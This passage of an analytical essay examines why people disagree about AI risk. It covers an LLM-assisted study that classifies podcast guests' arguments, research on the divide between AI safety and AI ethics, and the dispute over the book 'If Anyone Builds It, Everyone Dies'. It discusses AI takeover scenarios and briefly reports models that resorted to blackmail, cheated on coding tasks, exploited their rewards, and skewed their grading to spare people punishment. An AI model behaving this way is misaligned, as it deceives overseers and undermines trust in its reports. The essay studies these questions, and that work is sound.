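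This produced 1,943 conclusions, most of them with four to seven premises. When an argument seemed to need a premise that the speaker hadn't stated, the models added it. For example, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

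The models then sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On extinction, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. They labelled 82% of the pairs inconsistent, and only these counted as disagreements.

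The models searched each disagreeing pair for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same point. They labeled a divergence derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled some other divergence, and a root if it wouldn't. Suppose two people disagree about whether engineers will have time to add safeguards, but only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The disagreement about speed is then the root.

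### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun argues that people can manage the risks of AI, while Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven points where their arguments diverge, three of which are root disagreements.

- **A forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. Engineers will build systems as smart as a cat before anything smarter, and add guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people. The four derivative divergences all depend on this one.
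- **A causal claim:** LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure leaves no second chance.
- **A current fact:** LeCun relies on the record of countermeasures to past technologies. Yampolskiy's reply is that this record covers mistakes from which people could recover.

No one could settle the last of these by looking something up, because the two men could agree about the history of every past invention and still disagree about whether it is a guide to superintelligence. The label "current fact" therefore covers more than checkable facts, and disputes over checkable facts are probably even rarer than the study's figures suggest.

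Neither argument, as the models extracted it, contains an evaluative premise. Koçak and colleagues may well be right that both men consider extinction unacceptable, but they base that claim on their own interpretation of the debate.

The two men may also differ over how much risk is acceptable. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades without proving that one couldn't fail. Yampolskiy objects that formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as intended, can approach 100% certainty but never reach it. Someone willing to accept a small remaining risk could agree with much of both arguments. Disagreeing over whether to accept that risk would be a disagreement about values, which isn't one of the three roots.

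### What divides optimists from pessimists

Guests state facts far more often than values, so a count of divergences would reflect what they talk about as well as what divides them. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the root divergences with its share of the premises in the paired arguments. The table gives the results for extinction.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
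|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Forecasts account for more than twice their expected share of the roots, and current facts for about half of theirs. These figures come from 7,477 pairs but fewer than 200 conclusions, so a few unusual speakers could have distorted them. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing new samples of the conclusions, and every gap between actual and expected shares, except the one for definitions, was too large to attribute to chance.

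The three factual types make up 85% of the roots, but this supports the factual account less than it seems to, because they also make up 78% of the premises and a high figure was therefore likely. The shift within the factual category is more informative. It shows that the two sides mostly accept each other's account of the present and disagree about what will happen and why.

The result for values is weaker than it looks. Evaluations account for 16.1% of all divergences, including derivative ones, which is almost exactly their share of the premises. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree over values about as often as one would expect, but the models classified many of those disagreements as consequences of other ones. For instance, a person who thinks extinction is implausible will naturally think it wrong to spend much money on preventing it. If those classifications are correct, they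 support the factual account, because settling the facts would remove many of the value disputes. But distinguishing root disagreements from derivative ones is difficult, and the two models that worked independently both matched the final classification only 72.5% of the time.

### Jobs and companionship

The researchers applied the same method to the debates about whether AI will take people's jobs and whether it will damage human relationships. The table gives shares of the root divergences, and its last row gives the proportion of optimist–pessimist pairs that really contradicted each other.

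| | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluations | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Contradictory pairs | 82% | 37% | 26% |

The debate about jobs is even more factual than the one about extinction. Nearly half of its roots are forecasts, often about whether new kinds of work will replace the old ones as they have in the past. In the debate about relationships, values and definitions make up 40% of the roots, compared with 15% in the extinction debate.

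Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes the companion chatbot Replika, told Fridman that 80% of its conversations make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worried about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human contact. His argument is about whether people should want comfort from an artificial partner, and it doesn't dispute her figure. The models labelled every divergence between Kuyda and Huberman as evaluative.

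This contrast gives some reassurance that the models did not label almost everything as factual regardless of content. If they had, the results for Kuyda and Huberman would have resembled those for LeCun and Yampolskiy. However, the relationships debate contains only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, and chance could explain why values and definitions exceed their share of the premises there.

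An average for a whole debate can also mislead about two particular people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displacement will correct itself without government action. They also disagree about two questions of value, whether the transition is desirable on balance and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for emergency measures for those it harms. Values therefore account for half of the roots of their disagreement, compared with only 7% in the debate as a whole.

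### Emergence versus design

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the arguments about extinction by causal story, which gave 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones. The researchers then matched the two sides by hand and summarised the dispute as "emergence versus design".

On the design view, AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control. In six of the optimistic arguments, speakers claim that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, so a machine that people design will lack it. On the emergence view, AI is a process whose abilities and failures nobody can fully foresee. In the most common pessimistic story, which appears in 14 arguments from 12 speakers, a superintelligence develops goals that leave no place for humans.

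This summarizes one part of the debate well, but much of the catalogue doesn't fit it. Ten of the optimistic arguments are that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eight are that the real danger is people misusing AI. Someone could hold either view and still accept that a superintelligence, if it ever existed, would behave in ways its makers didn't intend.

The catalogue also contains a disagreement about values. Four speakers argued optimistically that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died. Two others argued pessimistically that machines will survive over cosmic timescales and humans won't. The two groups make nearly the same forecast but differ on whether to welcome it. So although LeCun and Yampolskiy may agree that human extinction is unacceptable, not every guest does.

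Some of the results changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, which used older language models and looked for a single root in each pair, definitions caused more disagreement than their share of the premises would predict, as did causal claims and forecasts. In the September 2026 version, definitions cause slightly less than expected. The earlier version also traced the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to one root, labelled factual, about whether design can make AI controllable at all. The later version compares different conclusions by the same two men, from the same interviews, and finds three roots, the most important of which is a forecast about gradual progress. Causal claims and forecasts were important in both versions, despite the change of models and rules, so their general importance deserves more confidence than the other findings, including the diagnosis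 of any one pair.

### How reliable are the labels?

Two human reviewers checked 200 arguments from a sample of thirty speakers. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the arguments without reservation. But they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models, not against the recordings, so they could have missed anything the summaries left out or distorted. They also checked only the extraction of arguments, not whether two conclusions really conflicted, what type a divergence was or which divergences were roots.

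The main evidence that those later stages are reliable is that the models tended to agree with each other. On extinction, the DeepSeek and Anthropic models both found about 74% of the final divergences, and they gave the same label to 85% of the ones they shared. That level of agreement is respectable, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The models' guesses matter most for claims about values. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument includes at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests left about 40% of their definitions and evaluations unstated, but only 5% of their forecasts. A critic could therefore object that the study finds few value disagreements because people often leave their values unstated.

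Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recover unstated premises, so an unspoken value can still show up as a source of conflict, as some did in the debate about relationships. They also cite the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where participants had months to bring up unstated values. It too traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs.

The first reply is only partly convincing, because the models fill in whatever would make an argument coherent. If two speakers never say how much risk they would tolerate, the models may assign both the same conventional attitude or leave the matter out, as they did with LeCun and Yampolskiy. The second reply is stronger because its evidence is independent, but that project left out policy preferences, where differences over acceptable risk would matter most.

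Most of the paired speakers had never debated each other. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a real exchange would resolve some differences through clarification or concession and create others. Many of the interviews were also recorded far apart in time. Altman's took place 313 episodes after Dalio's, and two people who describe the state of AI differently in different years can both be right.

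The results are also limited because one host chose the guests, who include investors, media figures and academics from unrelated fields. Four of the pessimistic arguments about extinction follow the plot of *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. The results describe how prominent people argue in public, and AI safety researchers might divide differently.

### Strategy and emphasis

None of the five labels is for strategy, so when a guest argued about what to do, the models had to classify the argument as something else. In one of the pessimistic stories, survival requires shutting down the large clusters of computer chips that AI developers use, which would take a public outcry that probably won't happen. This combines a policy with a belief about its feasibility, but the catalogue lists it as a causal mechanism. It does the same with four optimistic arguments that fear of doom leads to harmful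 restrictions and draws attention away from more concrete problems.

Labelling a strategic disagreement causal is reasonable where the disagreement comes down to beliefs about politics, but it means the 40% of roots labelled causal may include disagreements about laws and public opinion as well as about machines. Anyone who reads the figure as a measure of technical disagreement will overestimate how much computer scientists could settle.

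The choice of topics also made strategic disagreements harder to find. The models assigned 157 conclusions to the topic of regulation and governance, 38 of them optimistic and 65 pessimistic. These would have made about 2,470 pairs, slightly more than the jobs debate provided, but the researchers left this topic out of the paired comparison. The results would show much more about strategy if the researchers included it and reported judgements about actions separately from judgements about outcomes. The models already distinguish the two, but the published figures combine them.

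Rhetorical disagreement had even less chance of appearing, because the models were instructed not to count differences of emphasis as disagreements. If two guests shared every belief but differed over whether to talk about extinction or fraud, that difference would not be counted. The rule makes sense for a study of incompatible claims, but it means that the small number of rhetorical disagreements in the results is not evidence that rhetoric matters little.

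### Taking one argument apart by hand

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses philosophical analysis, which can examine a single argument more closely than a set of labels can. One argument it examines is the objection that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The paper reconstructs this objection, which sounds like a complaint about priorities, as a claim that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, and lets companies steer attention towards the future.

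The paper examines whether each supposed effect is real and whether talk of extinction causes it. For example, executives are prominent in policy debates, but the paper suggests this is more likely due to the power and money they already had. It also argues that warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulation today, because they widen the range of risks regulators must consider.

If this analysis is right, a large part of the distraction argument is a factual disagreement about how public attention works, and evidence about news coverage, funding and legislation could help settle it. A critic who turned out to be wrong on all of those points could still disagree about values, and maintain that people already suffering from AI deserve help first.

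### Safety and ethics researchers in print

The distraction argument usually sets people who work on AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias, against people who work on AI safety. Several studies have used publications to measure how far apart these fields are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by counting keywords typical of the two fields, then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

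Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, whereas random pairing between fields of similar size would give about half. The links between the fields depend on very few people and papers. Only 5% of papers provide more than 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within one field to 90.7%.

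The division may be less sharp than this suggests. By the same keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The published percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation includes only two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller probably either left out this mixed group or assigned each member to a side. Vocabulary is also an imperfect guide to what people study. Ethics researchers tend to write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", but both terms concern making an AI system's workings understandable.

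A co-authorship network can't show whether the two groups disagree, or about what, because people usually write papers with colleagues who share their training and methods. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the separation comes from the distraction argument and from the other side's complaint that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on. Their data are compatible with that, but also with the two groups working in different departments.

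*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) comes closer to measuring conflict, because it classifies AI ethics and AI safety papers by how they treat the other field. About 95% don't engage with it. Among ethics papers that refer to safety research, 5.5% confront it directly, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that refer to ethics. Open hostility is therefore rare in academic work and comes more often from the ethics side. People who know the dispute only from public quarrels will overestimate how much the two fields argue, and may not notice that most of their members have never explained why they disagree.

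Conference papers also miss much of the discussion about AI takeover, which happens on internet forums. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community that drew on its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they described close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned of an intellectual monoculture. This fits the idea that group membership influences opinions about AI risk, but people who have independently reached the same conclusion also tend to seek each other out. Observing a community after it has formed can't show whether the opinions or the membership came first.

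Studies of news coverage examine far more text but reveal less about people's reasons. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis by Fast and Horvitz of thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI, which found growing concern about loss of control alongside growing hope for benefits such as better healthcare. It also describes a study that sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate social risks, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that faster technological progress is the best way forward. Categories like these can show which message is spreading, but not whether two people who repeat different messages hold different beliefs. A journalist who writes about bias and one who writes about extinction may just have been given different assignments.

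## Case study: the dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public about the danger of superintelligence. Some of its critics also fear an AI takeover. One of them, the philosopher Will MacAskill, wrote a review that Rob Bensinger of MIRI badly misread. Several people then corrected Bensinger in public, and MacAskill explained what he had meant. Few disputes about AI risk leave such a clear record of one side misunderstanding what the other believed.

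### Three claims in one book

In *The statement “IABIED” is true* (the initials stand for the book's title), Kendiukhov separates three claims that readers could accept or reject independently: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should shut down the race to superintelligence.

In their main argument, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have little control over what an AI system will want once it becomes more capable, because they train it rather than writing its goals line by line. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. A superintelligence with similarly unplanned goals would use the Earth's resources for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect, even if it didn't hate anyone. Engineers couldn't solve this by trial and error,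 because they can only test their methods on systems too weak to take over, and those methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

The book's full claim is narrower than its title suggests: everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when that will happen. Raymond Arnold, who defends the book in *The title is reasonable*, points out that someone who expects the understanding of AI to improve dramatically before anyone builds a superintelligence hasn't yet disagreed with the title.

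The proposed policy is a worldwide ban on the race to superintelligence, with international monitoring of the chips used to train AI. Monitoring might apply to any collection of more than eight of the most advanced chips from 2024. One common chip of this kind cost about $30,000 in 2025. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as AI for medical research.

Kendiukhov complains that critics find fault with the book's arguments and then reject the title and the proposed halt as well. Kendiukhov is right that the title could be true even if some of the arguments fail, and that a halt could be wise even if the title is only fairly likely to be true. But Kendiukhov goes too far in claiming that the title would still hold if more than 95% of the arguments were wrong. A commenter who also thinks the title is largely true replied that it would be in serious doubt if even half of them failed,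 because the world would then have to be very different from how the book describes it.

Kendiukhov also moves too quickly from the claim in the book's title to the policy, arguing that a non-negligible risk and enormous stakes are enough to justify extraordinary precautions. This leaves out the other terms of the decision model, such as the chance of success. Kendiukhov rightly says that whether a halt is feasible is a separate question from whether it is desirable, but a campaigner has to answer both.

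Reviewers who judged the book's claims separately reached many different combinations of views. Mowshowitz collected many of their opinions in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* and *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The political writer Matthew Yglesias accepted that building a superintelligence with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous, but he doubted that anyone was about to build one and found the book's solutions unpersuasive. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, doubted that AI development was heading for human extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. John Pressman agreed with most of the book's individual statements but rejected its thesis. Mowshowitz praised the book but wanted to add "probably" to the title and did not endorse the policy it proposed.

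Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, rejects both the book's title claim and its proposed moratorium, but he titled his review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. According to Mowshowitz, he considers the first two parts the best introduction for a general audience and would tell readers to skip the third, on policy. Counting favourable reviews would therefore overstate support for a moratorium.

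Arnold sorts four of the better objections by the claim they threaten:

- An AI that cared about people even slightly might find it cheap to spare them, which is an objection to "everyone dies".
- AI systems could help researchers with safety, and coordination is easier now, while there are fewer and smaller developers. This is an objection to a complete halt.
- Somewhat more advanced models could teach researchers a great deal, which is an objection to halting now.
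- People could keep raising the cost of a takeover, so there may be no sharp line between AI that can defeat humanity and AI that can't. This is an objection to treating "it" as a single thing.

The second and third do not challenge the claim in the title. Arnold is unconvinced by most of these objections, but sorting them lets critics and defenders see which of the three claims they are arguing about.

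### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reading of it

MacAskill posted his review on Twitter, where it had more than a hundred thousand views. He thought the evolution analogy was weak and that the book skipped the most important period, when AI systems are roughly as capable as people and could do vast amounts of safety research. He also argued that a slightly misaligned AI, one whose goals differ a little from those its makers intended, might not be catastrophic. It might dislike risk, for example. In a later interview with Wiblin, he explained that such an AI would rather accept a modest, guaranteed payment than gamble on taking over the world.

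He wrote that the book's policy proposal was extremely unlikely to be adopted, could do harm by letting less advanced developers catch up, and distracted from more concrete measures. He also wrote that the risk of AI takeover was "enormously important".

Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats MacAskill's review as close to complacent. Bensinger took MacAskill to be "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen", to oppose government monitoring of computing power, and to trust whoever built a superintelligence to use it wisely. He wrote that nobody would load their family onto a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, and that someone who believed the risk from AI was that high should sound much more alarmed.

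Shlegeris called this description a ridiculous straw man and asked Bensinger what he had made of the phrase "enormously important". Bensinger said he had hardly noticed it. He had taken it as MacAskill's way of distancing himself from outright sceptics such as LeCun, so that his criticism of the book would carry more weight. He thought a polite academic might use the phrase even for a risk of 1 in 10,000. He also remembered MacAskill as having been mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes, which MacAskill disputes.

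Shlegeris thought MIRI staff often made two mistakes of this kind. When someone says that AI will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, MIRI staff take this as a plan that is supposed to guarantee safety. When someone says that an argument for disaster ignores a counterargument, they take this as a promise that there will be no disaster.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, traced part of the problem to a passage in which MacAskill quoted the book's demand that it become illegal for companies to "charge ahead" with AI as they have been doing, and then criticised the "positive proposal". Taken literally, MacAskill's criticism opposes almost any restriction on AI companies. Habryka suggested that MacAskill had meant to criticise an immediate and crude global ban, such as forbidding anyone to own more than eight advanced chips. Another participant objected that this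 misrepresented the book, which suggests eight chips as a threshold for monitoring.

MacAskill then replied himself, admitting that he had worded the passage poorly and accepting some of the criticism that his review lacked a sense of alarm. He denied that he wanted governments to do nothing, opposed monitoring, or trusted the builders of superintelligence. He said he expected people to ruin the future even if AI systems did what their makers intended.

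He said that he broadly agrees with Shlegeris and several other researchers that the risk of AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high", perhaps between 1% and 40%. They think people should respond with many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow down the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. His own estimate of the risk is 1% to 10%, depending on the exact definition.

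### What they turned out to share

MacAskill and Bensinger both consider AI takeover a serious danger and the present situation alarming. They also want governments to be able to monitor computing power and slow AI development in the future. One commenter had written that the option to slow down would be "extremely valuable". Bensinger said that adding that sentence anywhere in MacAskill's review would have made him feel dramatically more positive about it. MacAskill was very happy to adopt the sentence.

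Bensinger also hoped that he and MacAskill agreed about the recklessness of AI companies, but he was relying on Shlegeris's account of MacAskill's views, and MacAskill's reply didn't address the point. MacAskill wanted the option to slow down later, but said he was fairly agnostic about the pace of development and leaned towards thinking that a speed-up now would be mildly good. He reasoned that if AI began to automate AI research sooner, the process would take longer because developers would have less computing power, and society would recognise the problem earlier. Someone campaigning for an immediate moratorium would still have a large disagreement with him.

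The exchange shows that a misreading can hide a good deal of agreement, even between people who know the field well and use the same vocabulary. It can't show how often this happens, because the participants published their correction after someone noticed the misreading, and nobody reports misreadings that go unnoticed or reviews that readers understood the first time.

Nobody surveyed the review's readers, so we don't know how many misunderstood it. Bensinger still expected most of them to come away with roughly his first impression. Shlegeris disagreed, and said that AI models he had consulted described Bensinger's summary as inaccurate and unfair based on the review alone. This is some evidence that the text supported a better reading, but it doesn't show how people read it.

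### What remained

| Question | MacAskill | Yudkowsky and Soares | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI takeover? | 1% to 10% | Nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Factual |
| Could current kinds of safety work be enough, with help from AI? | Quite possibly | Almost certainly not | Factual |
| What should people push for now? | Many partial measures | A global halt | Strategic |
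| What should a popular book lead with? | A serious risk and many useful responses | Near-certain extinction | Rhetorical |

The numbers in the first row are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz reports that the authors put the chance of survival at about 0.5% to 2% if somebody builds a superintelligence by present methods, while MacAskill's figure is for the overall chance of takeover. Someone who accepted a 98% chance of death in the first case, but saw only a 10% chance of such a superintelligence ever being built, would have an overall estimate of 9.8%, which is within MacAskill's range.

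Shlegeris says MacAskill rejects the book's central claim, which Shlegeris describes as being that superintelligence built "with the current trends in AI progress" is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. But current trends include all the safety research that people will do along the way, whereas the book's own sentence applies only if understanding stays close to its present level. MacAskill hopes that AI systems will help researchers learn much more before superintelligence arrives. On Arnold's reading, MacAskill is predicting that the title's condition won't be met. So part of the dispute over the title is about what it means, and the factual part is about whether understanding will improve enough in time.

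Bensinger says the authors consider present safety research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this makes their confidence harder to justify, because they would have to know that all the work would fall short, even with help from human-level AI, extra time gained by keeping those systems under control, and deals with misaligned AIs. One commenter asked how anyone could be confident that it would be enough. That doubt is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't support a probability of failure close to 100%.

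Arnold gives three reasons to doubt that AI can do the safety research. There is no good material to train it on, because people can't reliably tell which human research on the problem is useful. An AI that can do months of open-ended research would have to pursue goals persistently, which would make it harder to keep obedient. Working on alignment would also teach it how to improve itself and manipulate people. These are all claims about how AI works, and experiments could test at least some of them.

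Clara Collier identified another factual question behind the dispute. Her *More Was Possible* criticises the book for leaving some of its premises unexplained. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the MIRI researcher Max Harms argued that people might learn something useful from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but they still wouldn't have experience with an AI that could succeed. Collier replied that their real disagreement was probably about whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. If she is right, they could stop arguing about the quality of the book and ask how much a failed takeover would teach engineers about preventing a successful one.

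MacAskill thinks his forecast of AI progress may explain much of why he is more optimistic than some of the researchers he otherwise agrees with. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make as much progress in one year as it would in three to five years at current rates. He gives much larger jumps a probability of 10% to 20%.

The choice between a halt and many partial measures depends largely on how much the partial measures achieve. Ten hypothetical measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would together remove about 65% of the total risk, but less than 10% if each removed only a hundredth. One commenter asked MacAskill how his small measures could add up to a delay of several decades or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. Mowshowitz similarly thinks political compromise is worthwhile only if the modest measures substantially improve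 the odds.

This strategic disagreement is therefore closely tied to the factual ones. Anyone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible with present methods will expect a very high risk and little benefit from partial measures. MacAskill noted that someone could in principle put the risk at 10% and still believe that only a moratorium would reduce it, but he didn't know anyone who did. If he is right, people's estimates of the risk often predict their views on the remedies.

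The dispute also concerns whether a global halt is feasible. MacAskill considers one extremely unlikely. Arnold agrees that it would be extremely difficult, but says he has heard no real argument that it is less possible than Donald Trump's presidency once seemed. That comparison is a reason not to rule out a halt, but it provides little evidence about whether rival governments would keep to a treaty.

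### Whether to lead with the strongest claim

Shlegeris and Bensinger agreed that claims much weaker than the book's title would be enough to support the most important decisions, such as monitoring computing power and preparing for a possible slowdown. They disagreed about who should have put those claims first. Shlegeris said the authors had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim and, in his opinion, had failed to justify it, so a reviewer could reasonably respond to the stronger claim. Bensinger accepted this, but thought reviewers who agreed with the weaker claims should say so prominently, especially to an audience of a hundred thousand people.

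Both have a point. When a book's title claims near-certainty, reviewers can fairly ask its authors to defend that claim. But readers of a hostile review may well assume, as Bensinger did, that the reviewer also rejects the weaker claims. Those weaker claims can also support monitoring without supporting a halt, which is the book's main demand. MacAskill, for example, accepts most of them and still opposes the halt.

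Arnold answers three complaints about the title, one of which is that the authors exaggerated. He replies that they literally believe it, and cites their years of consistent writing as evidence. This supports their honesty but doesn't show whether they are right.

Critics also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares are wildly overconfident and will discredit the whole field. Arnold is less confident than they are but sees no obvious errors in their reasoning. He adds that the book leaves readers room to reject some of its arguments. For example, to readers who hope that an AI might keep people as pets, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans keep dogs rather than wolves, and ask what the same transformation would do to people. The book's online supplement compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a miracle cure is conceivable.

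Arnold has the most sympathy for the third complaint, that extreme and simple views attract more attention than accurate ones. He recommends that people with more moderate views publish them, and would welcome people arguing publicly that everyone will *probably* die but that it's hard to know. He concedes that the book and its title may have been a mistake if the optimists turn out to be right about some things, so his defence of the title depends partly on the facts about AI.

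MacAskill worries that the book's message might lead people to neglect easier ways to reduce the risk, or to accept bad trade-offs, such as centralising AI development so much that a small group could seize power. People might also decide that a decades-long ban will never happen and give up. He described a conversation with someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but who took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development" and dismissed it as unrealistic. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big factor. If so, this misunderstanding may have cost the field a great deal of money, but the evidence is one conversation and a guess about its cause. MacAskill is undecided about whether the book's message does more good than harm, and doesn't think such effects justify misleading people about one's views.

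On the other side, Mowshowitz points to demands that once seemed hopelessly radical and later succeeded, such as the abolition of slavery. He also lists communism and fascism among the successes, so his examples show that making radical demands can work, but not that it serves good causes. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer, more prestigious groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity".

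Only part of the dispute over the title is purely rhetorical. A milder title would understate what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Shlegeris is less confident than they are, so using their title would mean overstating his own view. His main objection would probably disappear if he came to share their confidence. MacAskill's worry about defeatism would remain, because even a true message can make people give up.

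Some complaints were only about the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the prose tortuous and smug, and a bigger problem than the content. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* insists instead that all that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

### Is the case unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. This objection would apply just as well to a book with a milder title. In the chapter that explains why AI would have alien goals, the critics count about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, and find almost no research. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for an example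 of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

The book's online supplement lists some real cases, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human vices, and that such behaviour is rare.

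Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every new observation after the fact and never making clear predictions.

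Two of the critics' charges are in tension. They call the theory untestable, but they also say it would most naturally predict that people would often catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts that, it is testable. Their better charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares never specify which observations would change their minds. The two could answer it by naming some in advance.

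The comparison with the colleague is also imperfect, because nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that is too weak to win a conflict to behave well most of the time. Barnett and colleagues expect the same because they think training works. Good behaviour by weak systems is therefore little evidence for one theory over the other. The claim that people rarely catch AI systems plotting dates from late 2025.

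Barnett and colleagues argue that the analogy between evolution and AI training fails. Evolution can only change an animal's genes, which contain very little of what its brain later learns, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, since someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. A commenter replied that developers use a simple scoring rule and a standard procedure for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA, rather than choosing each connection. If that is right, developers have much coarser control than their access to every connection suggests.

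Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there is a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist people and AI that can destroy them. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, during which engineers can find and fix problems, as they have with each version of the models behind ChatGPT. This is also Collier's crux, and evidence about how well fixes carry over from weaker to stronger models would bear on it.

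Several people replied that logical arguments can count as evidence too. One commenter noted that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, and that when researchers produce warning signs in a laboratory, critics dismiss them as artificial. This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts only evidence from real disasters. But logic alone can't establish the book's premises about how training shapes goals.

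Another commenter said that an AI's preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, because a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too. A third person replied that Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument. Both are right, and the exchange illustrates Kendiukhov's distinction. Barnett and colleagues could refute the book's main argument without showing that its title is false.

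The dispute over MIRI's past predictions is easier to check. One commenter recalled seeing someone credit MIRI with predicting how today's AI systems would misbehave, and objected that researchers knew about such failures before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. Modern systems that exploit their rewards in similar ways therefore add little support to MIRI's theory in particular.

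This part of the dispute is factual, and the two sides divide over theory and evidence much as the groups in the adversarial collaboration did. The difference need not be permanent. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, had objected in its *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the review was republished, its author added that a new report from Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they believed a negative grade would lead to punishment for a transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when they believed a positive grade would. This is some evidence that the models had a preference of their own. But sparing someone from punishment is a very human preference, so the result supports Barnett and colleagues' view of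 what AI wants better than it supports Yudkowsky and Soares's.

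## Case studies of forecasts and plans that come apart

In the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most people's estimates of the danger matched the remedies they favored. The two matched less closely in two other public disputes. In 2025, forecasters who expected very different futures agreed on a list of policies. In the autumn of 2026, people alarmed by the same events called for measures ranging from a short wait between models to a worldwide halt.

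### Opposed forecasters with one list of policies

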